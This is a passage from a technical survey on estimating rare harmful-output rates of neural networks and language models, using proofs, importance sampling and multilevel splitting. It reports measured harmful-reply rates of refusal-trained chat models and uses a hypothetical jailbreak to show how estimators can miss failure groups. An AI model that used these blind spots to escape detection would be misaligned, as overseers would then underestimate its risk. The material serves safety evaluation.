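An older tool, ProVe_SLR, needed between four and a half and twelve and a half hours to find the exact values.

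Plain sampling would be far more precise than the proved bounds in the same time. One run of an ACAS Xu network takes about 13,000 multiplications. At a billion multiplications a second, an hour allows about 280 million runs, enough to estimate N4,9's violation rate with a standard error of about 0.0002 percentage points. The proved bounds are still 0.21 points apart after an hour, but they hold with certainty.

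The proof is more useful when combined with sampling. After the proof has run for an hour, the undecided boxes for N4,9 contain only 0.21% of the probability, and a tester can draw inputs from them directly. Each such input reduces the error as much as roughly 1,500 inputs drawn from the whole region. About three seconds of this sampling would therefore match the precision of an hour of plain sampling, and more would exceed it. Because the proof takes an hour however much sampling follows, it is worthwhile only for someone who needs extreme precision.

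The method's running time depends more on the number of input variables than on the size of the network. Boetius and colleagues also built a benchmark from US census data, in which a network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The algorithm must verify that the network predicts high incomes for women and men at similar rates. It finished within 30 minutes for up to seven input variables but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight, which allow 2.4 billion possible inputs. With four variables, the running time hardly changed between networks of ten neurons and networks of 10,000. But the larger networks were no better at predicting income, so their behaviour may have been no more complicated.

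The input distribution in this benchmark is a Bayesian network fitted to the census data. The proved bounds are exact for the fitted distribution, but the real population may differ from it.

### Describing the safe inputs

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that lead to them. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) finds regions that lie entirely inside the preimage. If the outputs are the safe ones, these regions can serve as S.

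The two-neuron network used earlier to explain region certificates is an example. Linear bound propagation could not certify the whole unit square, because its upper bound on the output, 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, exceeds the harmful level of 2.2 in one corner. But the bound is at most 2.2 wherever 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ is at most 1.7, which is true of 94% of the square. U is the remaining 6%, a triangle in that corner.

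If inputs are spread evenly over the square, D(U) is 0.06 and the tester needs about 17 times fewer samples. If most real inputs fall in that corner, D(U) is close to 1 and the same proof barely reduces the number of samples needed.

For larger networks, the algorithm splits the input space and derives new linear bounds for each part. This gives non-overlapping polytopes (regions with flat sides). *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to find regions that contain the whole preimage. Applying this extension to the harmful outputs produces a U directly.

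On a parking task, for a network with two inputs and two layers of ten neurons, an exact method took 53 minutes on average, while PREMAP took about a second to cover 95% of the preimage with four polytopes. For a controller with two layers of 256 neurons, PREMAP needed 677 polytopes and almost ten minutes to cover 75% of the preimage in the largest region tested.

If inputs are spread evenly, a proof that covers 75% of the safe inputs reduces the number of samples needed by at most a factor of about four. A thousandfold reduction requires at least 99.9% coverage. Zhang and colleagues found that, for their larger networks, the work needed increases sharply as coverage approaches 100%.

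The PREMAP experiments on images cover only small changes to a single picture. The network recognises handwritten digits, has six layers of 100 neurons and takes 784 pixel values as input. When each pixel could change by up to 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1, PREMAP took six minutes and 563 polytopes to reach 75% coverage. An ordinary processor could run the network almost three million times in that time. Checking whether an image lies in any of the polytopes may also be slow. Checking them one by one could take about 30 times as many multiplications as running the network, although a check that follows the order of the splits would need far fewer.

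Proving part of a region can be informative when a full proof fails. For changes of up to 0.04 per pixel, a leading verifier stopped after 267 seconds without a result. PREMAP took three seconds to find two polytopes that appeared to cover the whole region. Each polytope comes with a proof, but Zhang and colleagues estimate coverage from random points, so the estimate has sampling error. If N random points all fall inside the polytopes, up to about 3/N of the region may still lie outside.

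### Counting unsafe inputs

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) places a fine grid over the input space and counts the grid points at which a network violates a safety property. Its exact algorithm uses a verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains any unsafe points and whether it contains any safe ones. If the box contains both, the algorithm halves it and checks each half. In a small two-input example, the algorithm finds that 8,951 of 10,201 grid points (87.7%) are unsafe.

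Counting a network's unsafe inputs exactly is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as deciding whether any unsafe input exists. For networks with two layers of 32 neurons, the exact count took more than three hours with two inputs and had not finished after 24 hours with five inputs.

The faster algorithm, CountingProVe, has a small chance of error. It repeatedly splits the region in two and keeps one part at random, until the remaining box is small enough to count exactly. It then scales the count up to account for the discarded parts and multiplies it by 2^(−β) as a safety margin. A single result overestimates the true share with probability below 2^(−β). The algorithm repeats this t times and reports the smallest result as a lower limit, which is wrong with probability at most 2^(−βt). For an upper limit on the unsafe share, it computes a lower limit on the safe share and subtracts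 it from 1.

With β = 0.02 and t = 350, each limit holds with about 99% confidence. On one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe took about four hours to bound the violation rate between 0.45% and 5.01%. Ten thousand runs on random inputs would take about a tenth of a second at the speed assumed above and give a 99% interval at most about 1.2 percentage points wide.

CountingProVe has no advantage for very small risks either. Its safety margin of 2^(−0.02) lowers the safe share by 1.4%, so the upper limit on the unsafe share is at least 1.4% on average, even for a perfectly safe network. To lower this floor to one in a million at the same confidence, the tester must reduce β and raise the number of repetitions, t, to about 4.9 million. Plain sampling needs the same number of clean trials, because the two error probabilities follow the same formula. Each repetition of CountingProVe includes an exact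 count, while a sampling trial only runs the network once.

A complete proof is more valuable because the tester then needs no samples and no model of D. Marzari and colleagues report that the ACAS Xu property fails for 34 of the 45 networks. For the other 11, the violation rate is zero under any distribution over the situations the property covers.

### Weighting each cell by how often it is used

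Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, extend the division into S and U to many small cells. They call the deployment distribution the operational profile, a term from software engineering. If Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong, then the overall error probability is

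λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ.

A verifier can supply some of these local error rates. If it proves that the classifier is correct throughout a cell, λᵢ is 0. If it proves this for only part of a cell, the tester can conservatively assume the classifier is wrong on the rest.

Their main case study classifies points in a unit square. They divide the square into 250 × 250 cells, small enough that all the points in a cell should have the same correct label. They estimate Opᵢ by fitting a smooth density to the available data, and λᵢ by running the classifier on random points in each cell. A cell that contains no data has no known label, so they use the label the classifier gives most often there.

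| Dataset | Error on test data | Average error over cells | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, the weighting raises λ well above the plain average over cells, because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where most inputs fall.

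However, the estimates look too low. The method assumes that the data represent real use. If so, the error on the test data is an unbiased estimate of λ. That error is almost four times the method's estimate in the main example, and almost ten times its estimate for the sparse data. The likely cause is how the method labels empty cells, because an empty cell that the classifier consistently gets wrong counts as correct. This would also explain why the gap is smallest for the dense data, which leave fewer cells empty.

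The published 97.5% confidence upper bound for the main example is also 0.49%, so it doesn't allow for this error. The bound matches the paper's formula only if the figures listed as variances are really standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound should be about 0.9%.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 250 divisions per input, eight inputs would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed each image in two datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects, to 8 or 16 numbers and examined only the most frequently used cells. They examined 170,000 cells for the digits at 0.43 seconds each (about 20 hours) and 23,000 for the objects at 6.74 seconds each (about 43 hours).

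Examining only the common cells limits how low the estimate can go. Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing enough cells to cover, for example, 99% of the probability and setting λᵢ to 1 for all the others. The estimate then cannot fall below 1%. To support a claim of one in a million, the examined cells would have to cover at least 99.9999% of use.

### What stands in the way for language models

The largest recent proofs over whole input spaces are still for small networks. Athavale and colleagues verified networks with up to 561 inputs, including one that recognises human activity from wearable sensors. They started from the property that no small change to an input can overturn a high-confidence answer. If this holds, the share of inputs whose answers a small change can overturn is at most the share answered with low confidence, which a tester can estimate by running the network once on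 each sampled input. They found this property too strict for some networks that seem secure, so they also verified a weaker version that only rules out a change from one high-confidence answer to another.

Prompts are sequences of tokens, which don't divide naturally into boxes. The box method exceeded its time limit with 2.4 billion possible inputs, and even a small model's vocabulary allows about 7 × 10⁴⁶ ten-token prompts. PREMAP and the ACAS Xu tools could in principle work on the numbers that represent each token inside the model, but most points in that space don't correspond to any text. The cell method requires nearby inputs to have the same correct label, but changing one word in a prompt can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one.

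Finding the probability of a set of prompts may be easier than proving that the model is harmless on all of them. A second language model, used as the model of D, can calculate the probability of any opening words and generate prompts that begin with them. The tester could then calculate D(U), the probability of the unproven prompts, and sample from U directly. But no current verifier can prove that a large model is harmless on every prompt with a given opening, so nearly all prompts would remain in U.

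The decomposition is already useful when ordinary software handles most requests. Suppose a bank's assistant answers 99.9% of queries with fixed texts that are harmless whatever the question, and passes the rest to a language model. D(U) is then 10⁻³, and the tester can use the routing log to find the queries in U and sample them directly. Showing that at most one query in 100 million leads to harm would take about 300,000 sampled replies from the language model, all harmless, instead of the 300 million needed if the model answered every query.

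## What can importance sampling add, and when does it mislead?

A proof saves samples when it lets the tester ignore most of the traffic. Importance sampling is meant to save samples without a proof. The tester draws from a proposal distribution, in which failures are common, and weights each failure to correct for how much more often it appears there than in the traffic.

### The estimator

Let z stand for a whole exchange, meaning a prompt together with the model's reply. Its original probability f(z) is the frequency of the prompt in D times the probability that the model gives that reply. Let q(z) be its probability under the proposal, and let h(z) be 1 if the oracle flags the exchange and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) leaves the population risk unchanged:

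P = Σ f(z) · h(z) = Σ q(z) · w(z) · h(z), where w(z) = f(z) / q(z).

The last sum is the average of w(z) · h(z) over exchanges drawn from q. A tester who draws n exchanges from q can therefore estimate P by

(1/n) · Σ w(zᵢ) · h(zᵢ).

This estimate is unbiased as long as q gives a positive probability to every harmful exchange that could really occur. Its average over many repetitions of the test is then exactly P.

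In the four-prompt assistant, a million queries lead on average to one harmful reply about medicine, one about cleaning products and two to the jailbreak. If a proposal made each of these harmful exchanges 100,000 times as common, harm would appear in 40% of draws, and every harmful draw would have a weight of 1/100,000. A thousand draws would contain about 400 harmful ones, giving an estimate of 400/100,000/1,000, or four in a million, with a standard error of about 4% of that estimate. Plain sampling would need 167 million queries to be as precise.

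The weight depends on f(z), which includes the prompt's frequency in real use, and nobody can calculate that frequency. A tester can avoid this problem by drawing prompts from the logs as usual and using the proposal only for the reply. The prompt's frequency then cancels, and the weight is a ratio of two probabilities that the models compute. But this doesn't make rare prompts more common in the sample, so the jailbreak would still turn up only ten times in a million draws.

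### What makes a proposal good

The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · [Σ f(z)² · h(z) / q(z) − P²].

The variance is zero for one proposal, q(z) = f(z) · h(z) / P, which draws only harmful exchanges, in their original proportions. Every weight then equals P, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing P, but it is a useful target to approximate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. If r is the share of draws that are harmful, the variance divided by P² is

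(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where χ² measures how far the mix of harmful outputs under the proposal departs from the original mix. In the example, r is 0.4 and χ² is 0. A proposal that produces a great deal of harm can still be a bad one if it produces the wrong kinds, because χ² can grow without limit.

### Why long replies are difficult

The weight of a reply is a product with one factor per token. Suppose that at every step the original model chooses between two words with a probability of 0.5 each, while the proposal chooses one with a probability of 0.6 and the other with 0.4. Each token then multiplies the weight by either 5/6 or 5/4, even though the choice has no bearing on harm.

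The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by 4.2% per token. It is 59 times as large after 100 tokens and about 730 million times as large after 500. The number of samples needed grows at least as fast. A typical weight after 500 tokens is around 1/24,000, so most estimates would be far too low, and a very few would be enormously too high.

Angell and colleagues limit this growth by sampling only the opening tokens of a reply from the proposal. The original model generates the rest, so each later token contributes a factor of 1 to the importance weight.

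A defensive mixture is a more general safeguard. For each draw, the tester samples from the original model with probability a and from the proposal otherwise. The mixture gives every exchange a probability of at least a · f(z), so no weight can exceed 1/a. If a is 0.1, the cap is 10, and the average squared value of an observation rises by at most 11%.

The cap depends on mixing whole replies. If the tester instead blends the two models' probabilities at every token, each token's factor in the weight is at most 1/a, but the product over T tokens can reach (1/a)ᵀ. Even when the original model supplies 90% of every blend, that limit is about 38,000 for a 100-token reply and about 10²³ for a 500-token reply. Angell and colleagues blend token by token, which gives every possible reply a nonzero probability under the proposal but doesn't keep the weights small.

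### The first benchmark for language models

Wu and Hilton built a test in 2024 to check such estimates against known answers. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight distributions of random input. A run counted as a failure if the model's most probable next token was a particular target token. To get the known answers, they ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution, then selected up to 256 target tokens with failure probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had a budget of about 65,000 runs per estimate, so plain sampling would probably find no failures.

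These models were deterministic, so the proposals had to change the inputs. One method changes the probability of each token at each position separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each token raises the model's score for the target, then makes the tokens that raise it more common. It cannot represent dependencies between positions, which matter when, for example, the target appears only if the last two input tokens match.

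The other method can. It takes a random walk through whole inputs, swapping one token at a time and using gradients to propose the swaps. A rule for accepting or rejecting each swap makes the walk visit each input in proportion to its desired probability. The table shows the factor by which a typical estimate was wrong, calculated from the published squared errors.

| Model | Same guess for every token | Each position separately | Random walk |
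|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 13 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 2 layers | 14 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 4 layers | 14 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

The random walk did better on the largest model, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there. Both methods also beat one that extrapolates from the model's internal activations. But results varied widely between distributions, and on strings of Spanish tokens the random walk was only slightly better than a constant guess.

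The errors in the table are smaller than those a tester would face in practice. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a curve fitted to target tokens whose true probabilities they knew, which turned estimates of zero into small positive numbers. Someone testing a new model has no known probabilities to fit a curve to. The reference values are also imprecise for the smallest probabilities, since an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion trials.

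Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can serve as a proposal distribution if the tester can compute the importance weights. This would turn a list of successful attacks into an estimate of frequency. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says in its summary, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, that more elaborate sampling methods might have done better than either of Wu and Hilton's.

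### Harmful replies from chat models

Angell and colleagues moved to full replies from models of practical size. They first measured how often five models trained to refuse harmful requests produced harmful replies when given the same request repeatedly. They used 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak wording.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
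|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Mistakes by the judge could inflate the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged reply even if the model never did harm. The figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's false-alarm rate is well below one in 10,000, at least on that model's replies.

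For the estimates, the researchers sampled from altered copies of each target model that give harmful replies more often. The copies differ in how strongly they depart from the original, how many opening tokens they write, and how much of the original model they blend in. A stronger alteration produces more harmful replies but makes the weights more uneven. The researchers tried random settings on 10% of the requests and chose the settings that gave the highest probability to the harmful replies found, counting each reply by its weight. They used the resulting copy as the proposal for every request.

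Importance-sampling estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000. The researchers report an overall saving of 10 to 20 times and say that 500 samples can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. They also measured flattery and made-up facts in two of the models, using 20 innocuous but leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

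We can learn little from this comparison about risks much below one in a thousand. If brute force finds a single harmful reply in 10,000, the 95% interval for the risk runs from 2.5 to 560 in a million, so almost any estimate would agree with it. The comparison also leaves out requests for which brute force found no harmful replies. For one of the requests, importance sampling estimated the risk as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and exactly 0 for Qwen2.5-7B. Brute-force counting could not confirm the Phi-4 estimate, and the estimate of 0 for Qwen2.5-7B means only that no harmful reply appeared in the sample.

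### Reaching one in a billion

Testing an estimator on rarer events requires a reference value that doesn't come from counting occurrences. Yang and colleagues got one by using very simple events, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in a short text. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and adding up the chosen token's probabilities until it first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. Each generated text therefore contributes information about every token in the vocabulary, including those that don't appear in it. For the rarest events, with probabilities near 10⁻⁹, the reference values have standard errors of about 1%.

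They propose training a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing from the original. The penalty gets stronger when the importance weights become uneven and weaker when they are stable. The table shows how many samples are needed on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value.

| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Samples from the proposal | Compute saved, including training |
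|---|---|---|---|---|
| One given token within 50 tokens (average of ten events) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,100 | 949-fold |
| "the", "was" and "connect" in that order within 10 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| The same three words in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| "the", "was" and "and" in that order within 10 tokens | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | none (59 times as much compute) |

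Training the proposal for a single token took 38,400 generated texts, so the method is worthwhile only for events that are rare enough. It saves less when the words can come in any order, because the proposal must cover every order in the right proportions.

These events are also unusually easy to train for, because training can directly raise the probability of the relevant token. For real harm, the tester would need some other signal that increases as harm becomes more likely. Yang and colleagues suggest that for an agent destroying data, the signal might be based on the delete command, which is necessary for the harm but not sufficient. A signal that is too broad wastes samples on harmless outputs, but one that misses some kinds of failure is worse, because the penalty cannot bring those failures back into the samples.

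In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) avoid training. They choose a numerical score, such as reading difficulty, and favour texts with extreme scores. Their sampler cuts a text at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the result according to its score. The model's token probabilities cancel out of the weights, which removes the long product of ratios. The weights then depend only on the score and a few constants estimated from the samples. They demonstrated the method on an eight-million-parameter model trained on children's stories.

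Yang and colleagues ran this sampler on their token events with 1.38 times as much computing as their own method used. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. A walk that rewrites one text at a time can easily fail to reach an isolated group of failures. Dorman and colleagues developed and demonstrated the sampler for scores that change gradually, so this test used it outside that setting.

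### Missing a group of failures

A tester of the four-prompt assistant might know about the medicine and cleaning questions but not the jailbreak. The tester builds a proposal in which harmful replies to each of the two known questions make up a quarter of all draws. Harmful replies to the jailbreak still make up only two in a million.

A thousand draws then contain about 500 harmful replies, each with a weight of four in a million. The estimate is two in a million, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 2.1, but the true risk is four in a million. Nothing in the sample reveals the error, because it contains hundreds of harmful replies, all with equal weights.

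The estimator is still unbiased. About one test in 500 includes a harmful reply to the jailbreak. That reply has a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about 1,000 in a million. These rare estimates, which are far too high, make up for the half missing from all the others. The true standard error is about 45 in a million, about 700 times the standard error calculated from a typical sample.

The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, cannot detect this. It is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, and it falls when a few weights dominate. Here, computed over the harmful draws, it takes its best possible value. Yang and colleagues use it to adjust their training but acknowledge that observed weights cannot show whether the proposal covers failures that have not appeared. A defensive mixture doesn't solve the problem either. It caps the weight of a harmful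 reply to the jailbreak, but such a reply would still almost never appear in a thousand draws.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, observed the same problem in a model that writes code. They trained Qwen3-8B to write more secure functions, then used a series of altered models that write insecure code steadily more often. From 1,024 samples of one altered model, they estimated the original model's failure rate and compared it with a direct count from up to several hundred thousand samples. They also checked what share of the failures in the direct count matched a program among the altered model's failures. These are five of their twelve results.

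| Directly counted failure rate | Share of failures matched | Importance sampling estimate ÷ direct count (95% interval) | Extrapolated estimate ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 0.013 (0.008 to 0.02) | 1.31 |
| 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 11 (0.19 to 52) | 0.86 |
| 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 12% | 0.041 (0.021 to 0.091) | 0.12 |
| 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 94% | 0.80 (0.50 to 1.33) | 1.86 |
| 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 97% | 1.08 (0.58 to 1.91) | 1.88 |

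In the top row, importance sampling gave about 1% of the true rate, with an interval that excluded anything above 2%. In the next row, one rare failure appeared by chance and pushed the estimate far too high. The estimates were good when the altered model produced the same programs as the original, but a tester can calculate the share of matching programs only after making the direct count that importance sampling is meant to replace.

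Over all twelve cases, importance sampling had a median error of a factor of 1.3, slightly better than the extrapolated estimate's 1.4. But its errors were much more scattered, so the median is a poor guide to its worst error.

The extrapolated estimate uses the same sample differently. The researchers measure the altered model's failure rate, calculate how quickly the logarithm of that rate changes with the strength of the alteration, and extrapolate in a straight line back to the original model. The sample doesn't have to contain every kind of failure, but the method assumes that the relationship stays linear all the way back. In 37 of 41 cases, which included simpler one-line tasks, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count. One of the four misses was too low by a factor of eight, which is the more dangerous kind of error because it makes the model look safer than it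 is.

Making failures more common can also make importance sampling worse. In another test on the one-line tasks, Reichherzer and colleagues gradually strengthened the alteration. At a moderate strength, all 35 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. At the next strength, the typical error was still small, but one estimate was too low by a factor of 283. A single piece of code had accounted for 99.1% of that estimate at the weaker setting, and the sample from the more strongly altered model did not contain it.

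Some of the missed failures were false positives from the oracle. In two of the function-writing cases, every failure in the direct count was a program that loaded its data safely but failed the security test because it didn't handle an error. Those programs did not show the vulnerability the test was designed to find. The estimates were still wrong, because they were meant to measure how often the oracle flagged a program.

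### A sound lower limit, but not an upper one

Missed failures make an estimate too low, so importance sampling still supports a lower limit on P. The gambler from the section on ordinary sampling can bet that the observations will be high. To test whether P could be as low as m, the gambler multiplies their money by 1 + λ(X/m − 1) after each observation X = w(z) · h(z), with λ between 0 and 1. If P is m or less, the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 5%, however extreme the weights are. With λ set at 0.09 in advance, the sample that missed the jailbreak gives a lower limit of 1.8 in a million with 95% confidence, which is below the true P of four in a million.

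An upper limit has to allow for failures anywhere outside the sample, and no choice of proposal can improve on plain sampling in the worst case. To see why, suppose the model is deterministic and each input is randomly made harmful with probability s. If no single input accounts for much of the traffic, harmful inputs make up almost exactly a share s of D.

A tester now examines n inputs, chosen by any method, including a search that learns from earlier results. Each new input is harmless with probability 1 − s, whatever the others showed, so the test finds no harm with probability at least (1 − s)ⁿ. This probability is an average over all possible placements of the failures, so for at least one placement the chance of finding no harm is at least that high.

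As with certificates on sampled inputs, no valid method can therefore give a 95% upper limit below about 3/n after n harmless inputs. Plain sampling from D achieves that limit for every placement, so no proposal can do better across all placements. The same argument applies to replies if no single reply is very likely.

A defensive mixture keeps the upper limit valid but raises it. If a fraction a of the draws comes from the original distribution, and failures make up a share s of that distribution, each draw has a probability of at least a · s of being a failure. After n draws without harm, the upper limit is therefore 3/(a·n). That is twice the limit for plain sampling if half of the draws come from the original distribution, and ten times if a tenth do.

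Real failures are not scattered at random, and a tester who understands a model may well know where to look. This makes a good estimate more likely, but confidence in the estimate then comes from the tester's understanding rather than the sample. Only a proof about the inputs outside the sample can lower the guaranteed limit.

### Combining importance sampling with a proved boundary

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Deep-PrAE; Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) developed a method of this kind for physical systems such as self-driving cars. The inputs are random disturbances, such as the movements of the car ahead, with a known distribution. The method relies on failures being monotone, meaning that if a set of disturbances causes a crash, any set at least as large in every respect also causes one.

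Under this assumption, every safe run certifies a whole region, because disturbances that are no larger in any respect must be safe too. The remaining inputs form an outer approximation of the failure set, which contains every failure and probably some safe inputs. Its probability is an upper limit on P.

For example, suppose there are two independent disturbances, each with a standard normal distribution, and the car is safe at (3, 2) and at (2, 3), measured in standard deviations. A crash is then possible only if either disturbance exceeds 3 or both exceed 2. The probability of that is 0.32%, so these two runs prove that P is at most 0.32%. Two runs on random inputs without a crash would give a 95% upper confidence limit of 78%.

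With many disturbances, the outer approximation has a complicated shape, and its probability may be too small to estimate by plain sampling. Deep-PrAE therefore trains a neural network to describe a region that contains it. Because this description is explicit, an optimiser can search the region for its dominating points, the most likely points in each part of it. The proposal draws from normal distributions centred on these points, so it can cover every part of the region, including parts where the tester has never seen a crash.

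The result is an efficient estimate of an upper limit on P, which may be well above P if the outer approximation includes many safe inputs. The guarantee fails if the system is not monotone, for example if a car handles an abrupt stop correctly but fails to react to a gentle one. Prompts have no comparable ordering by danger, so a harmless reply to one prompt doesn't prove that the replies to others will be harmless.

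## How do splitting methods reach probabilities near one in a billion?

Splitting requires a severity score for every output, harmless or not, that reaches a threshold τ exactly when the oracle counts the output as harmful. Unlike importance sampling, it does not require a proposal that makes harm more common or the probabilities needed to calculate the weights.

Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber developed one version of splitting to test watermark detectors (*Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities*, 2011). A disc player that refuses to play watermarked files should almost never refuse an unmarked one, and manufacturers claimed a false-alarm probability of 10⁻¹². The detector was a black box, so nobody could calculate importance weights for it.

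### One rare event as a series of common ones

Choose a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … that ends at τ. An output that reaches τ has also passed every lower level, so

P = Pr(score ≥ L₁) × Pr(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(score ≥ τ, given that it passed the level before).

If each factor is one in ten, nine of them multiply to one in a billion. A thousand samples are enough to estimate a probability of one in ten.

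To estimate the first factor, the tester draws a pool of 1,000 inputs from D, runs the model on each and sorts them by score. L₁ is the lowest score among the top 100. The tester then discards the other 900 inputs and copies the survivors until the pool is full again. The method's full name is adaptive multilevel splitting, and it is adaptive because it sets the levels during the run.

Exact copies add no information, so the tester changes each one with a Markov chain, a series of small random moves. Suppose D draws every token of a prompt independently. Each move redraws one token from D, and the tester runs the model on the new prompt. If the score is at least L₁, the tester keeps the new prompt, and otherwise restores the old one. This rule excludes prompts below L₁ without favouring higher scores among the rest, so it preserves their relative probabilities under D. After enough moves,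 the pool is a fresh sample from D restricted to prompts that score at least L₁.

The top tenth of this pool sets L₂, and the cycle repeats until at least a tenth of the pool is harmful. If eight rounds each kept a tenth, and 12% of the final pool is harmful, the estimate is 10⁻⁸ × 0.12, or 1.2 in a billion. The tester also has 120 harmful examples to study, though some may be near-copies.

Structural engineers use the same method and call it subset simulation. According to Guyader and colleagues, the engineers who introduced it did not connect it to splitting, so specialists in rare events overlooked their work.

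### How precise splitting can be

The version that Guyader and colleagues analysed removes only the lowest-scoring input at each step and replaces it with a new draw from above that score. With N inputs in the pool, each step removes about 1/N of the remaining probability. If the lowest score passes τ after M steps, the estimate is

(1 − 1/N)ᴹ.

The precision depends on how much M varies from run to run. Define an input's depth as ln(1/r), where r is the probability that a random input from D scores at least as high. If the score is continuous, depth follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever the model. The lowest of N such depths averages 1/N. The exponential distribution has no memory, so the next step also adds 1/N on average, and so does every step after it. To estimate a probability p, the pool has to climb to a depth of ln(1/p), so M follows a Poisson distribution with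 mean N · ln(1/p). The relative error of the estimate is then about

√(ln(1/p) / N).

For p = 10⁻⁹, ln(1/p) is 20.7. With N = 1,000, a run takes about 20,700 steps and has a relative error of √0.0207, or 14%. Plain sampling would need about 48 billion samples for the same precision.

The number of steps also gives a confidence interval. A Poisson count of M has a standard deviation of about √M, so the 95% limits on ln(1/p) are roughly (M ± 1.96√M)/N. A run that ends after 20,713 steps gives an estimate of 1.0 in a billion, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.33 in a billion.

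The next table shows how the work grows as the event gets rarer, with the relative error fixed at 14%. It assumes 20 Markov moves per replacement, the number that Guyader and colleagues used.

| Probability | Pool size | Model runs with splitting | Plain samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 333 | 46,000 | 48,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 667 | 185,000 | 48 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 415,000 | 48 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 1,333 | 738,000 | 48 trillion |

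Splitting has no real advantage at one in a thousand. At one in a billion, it needs over 100,000 times fewer runs.

Guyader and colleagues tested the method on a watermark detector whose false-alarm probability, 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹, they could calculate exactly. They ran the method 100 times at each of several pool sizes, and the spread of the estimates closely matched the formula. They described the problem as extremely regular and acknowledged that the method would do worse on others.

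*Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proved that the estimate is unbiased however many inputs the tester removes at each step, and that removing one at a time is most efficient. Keeping the top tenth in each round would double the error in the example to about 28%, but it lets the tester move all the copies at once, which is convenient on hardware that processes inputs in batches.

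### What the formula assumes

These results assume that every replacement is an independent draw from exactly the right distribution, which Bréhier and colleagues call a severe limitation in practice. A Markov chain only approximates such draws, and the resulting bias and correlation disappear completely only as the number of moves goes to infinity. Small moves leave a copy close to the original, while large moves are usually rejected because they fall below the level.

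The score also has to lead towards the failure, so inputs that pass an intermediate level should be connected to the harmful ones by small changes that stay above that level. This is hard to ensure when the failures form several separate groups, which Kanjilal and Bect (2026) call a prominent challenge. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022) note in *Branching Subset Simulation* that either the shape of the input space or the behaviour of the score can keep the chain from exploring everything it should. *Subset sampling method*, in the documentation for the statistical software library OpenTURNS, warns that the method does not converge to the true probability for some failure regions.

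A tester can look for such problems by repeating the run with fresh inputs. If the results differ by much more than the formula predicts, something is wrong. If the results agree, that is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, as the following example shows.

Suppose a judge rates the danger of each reply from 0 to 10, and only a 10 counts as harm. More advanced chemistry questions get replies with higher ratings, but never above 8. One query in a million is an oddly worded jailbreak that produces a 10, so the true risk is one in a million. Changing any word of the jailbreak produces a refusal rated near 0.

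A pool of 1,000 inputs has a 99.9% chance of containing no jailbreak. The first survivors are chemistry questions, and each later pool contains more advanced ones. To reach the jailbreak by changing one word at a time, the chain would have to pass through prompts rated near 0, which it rejects. The levels approach 8 but never reach 10. If the tester stops once the estimate falls below one in a trillion, the estimate will be too low by a factor of at least a million.

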